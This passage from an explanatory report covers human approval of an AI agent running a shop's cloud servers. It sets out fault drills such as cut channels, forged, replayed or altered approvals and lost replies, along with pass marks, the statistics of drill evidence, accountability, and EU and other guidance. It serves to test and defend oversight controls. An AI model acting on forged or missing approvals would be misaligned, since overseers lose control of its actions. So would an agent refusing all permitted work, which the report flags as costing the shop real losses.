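| Overload it | Raise requests from 30 to 120 an hour | The gateway raises an alarm before requests start to expire |
| Send invalid approvals | Replay one, alter one and sign one with a withdrawn key | The gateway refuses all three and alerts a person |
| Lose a reply | Let a storage order succeed, then drop the answer | The shop gets one extension |

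The test system must have its own passwords and no route to the live servers, or a mistake in a drill could delete real data. Some drills should combine faults, for example by cutting the engineer's connection and then sending a forged approval. Every drill should also include the return to normal operation, because stopping once the agent has halted safely would leave that part of the plan untested.

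### What result should fail the plan

The owners should set the pass marks before a drill, so they aren't tempted to loosen them to excuse a poor result. The limits below are examples for the shop.

| Measure | How to count it | Result that fails the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the start of the fault until the gateway declares it | More than 15 minutes |
| Actions outside the limits | Actions with neither a valid approval nor a place in the envelope | One |
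| Invalid approvals accepted | Forged, altered, replayed or expired approvals that the gateway acts on | One |
| Repeated actions | Orders that take effect more than once | One |
| Harm from stopping | Estimated loss from work the agent couldn't do | More than $1,000 when the envelope permits the repair |
| Time to recovery | From the channel's return until the shop has accounted for every action and resumed normal approval | More than two hours |

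The count of actions should come from the cloud company's log, since a faulty gateway may not record what it let through. The table should include harm from stopping, because otherwise an agent that refuses all work would get an excellent score. If a lost reply makes the shop buy storage twice, the plan fails the test even though the mistake cost only $50, because the same fault could repeat a large payment.

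A run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it looks. If the plan fails with probability *p* and the drills are independent, the chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Drills with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
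| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to HearthNet's five correct refusals of stale commands. With no failures in 30 drills, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Mixing different types of drill weakens the evidence for each type. If the 30 consist of ten cuts, ten slowdowns and ten overloads, the upper limit on the failure rate for each type is 26%.

At AWS's rate of two full drills a year, 30 drills would take 15 years. The shop could run an automated drill every night and reach 299 in about ten months. But running the same script 299 times mostly shows that the script still works, so the drills need to vary in fault, time and people. Changes to the gateway also make older results less relevant.

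Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. If the gateway accepts one replayed approval, the shop knows a check is broken and can repair it the same day.

### Who signs and who answers

The person who signs the plan should have the authority to accept the losses it allows, which in the shop means an owner. The engineers can write the plan, but somebody else should run the drills, because people tend to test the failures they have already thought of. Before signing, the owner should see the worst-case losses, the latest drill results and the remaining faults.

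Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Actions the engineer approved trace to the engineer, while a restart under the envelope at 2:20 traces to the owner who signed the envelope. Blaming the on-call engineer for an action the plan allowed without review would be unfair and would leave the owner little reason to keep the limits tight.

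Surapani and colleagues assign operational responsibility to the organisation that deploys the agent. The shop can still seek compensation from a supplier whose software was defective, but a customer who lost an order needs a named person at the shop to complain to. The logs should provide evidence for that complaint. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, when the request was sent and answered, the decision and any escalation. The shop should also record which version of the envelope was in force.

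### What the law and official guidance cover

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

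These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

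The shop's agent may never be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and eight areas of use, including education and the administration of justice. It probably doesn't include a program that restarts web servers for a shop.

Article 14 doesn't cover missing or forged approvals. Its closest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule in effect fails closed if the second person can't be reached. But it doesn't specify how to check that a confirmation is genuine, or what to do about earlier matches if a confirmation was false. The Commission has to publish guidelines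 on applying this part of the Act and could answer those questions there.

The 2026 consensus document from Singapore recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through controls the agent can't tamper with. Responses should range from slowing the agent down to ending its run, and whoever controls the environment where it runs should undo its effects when necessary. The document also warns that attackers may wear reviewers down with requests. However, its principles on interruption and human oversight don't set out what an agent may do while approval is unavailable, or how to restore an approval channel after a forgery.

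AWS gives the most practical advice about an absent reviewer. It recommends setting a deadline and, if the reviewer misses it, turning to a second reviewer or a safe default, which typically means blocking the action. For changes to an agent's own design, though, AWS accepts automatic approval of low-risk changes when the approver doesn't answer in time. A company that applied the same rule to an agent's live actions could let the agent act because nobody replied.

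Forgery gets less attention. AWS's *Appendix A* lists its recommended practices for agents, including a group on protecting human oversight from manipulation, but none of the titles under operations, security or reliability mentions forged approvals or restoring an approval channel. A company could follow the whole list and still have no written procedure for when an engineer denies approving an action.
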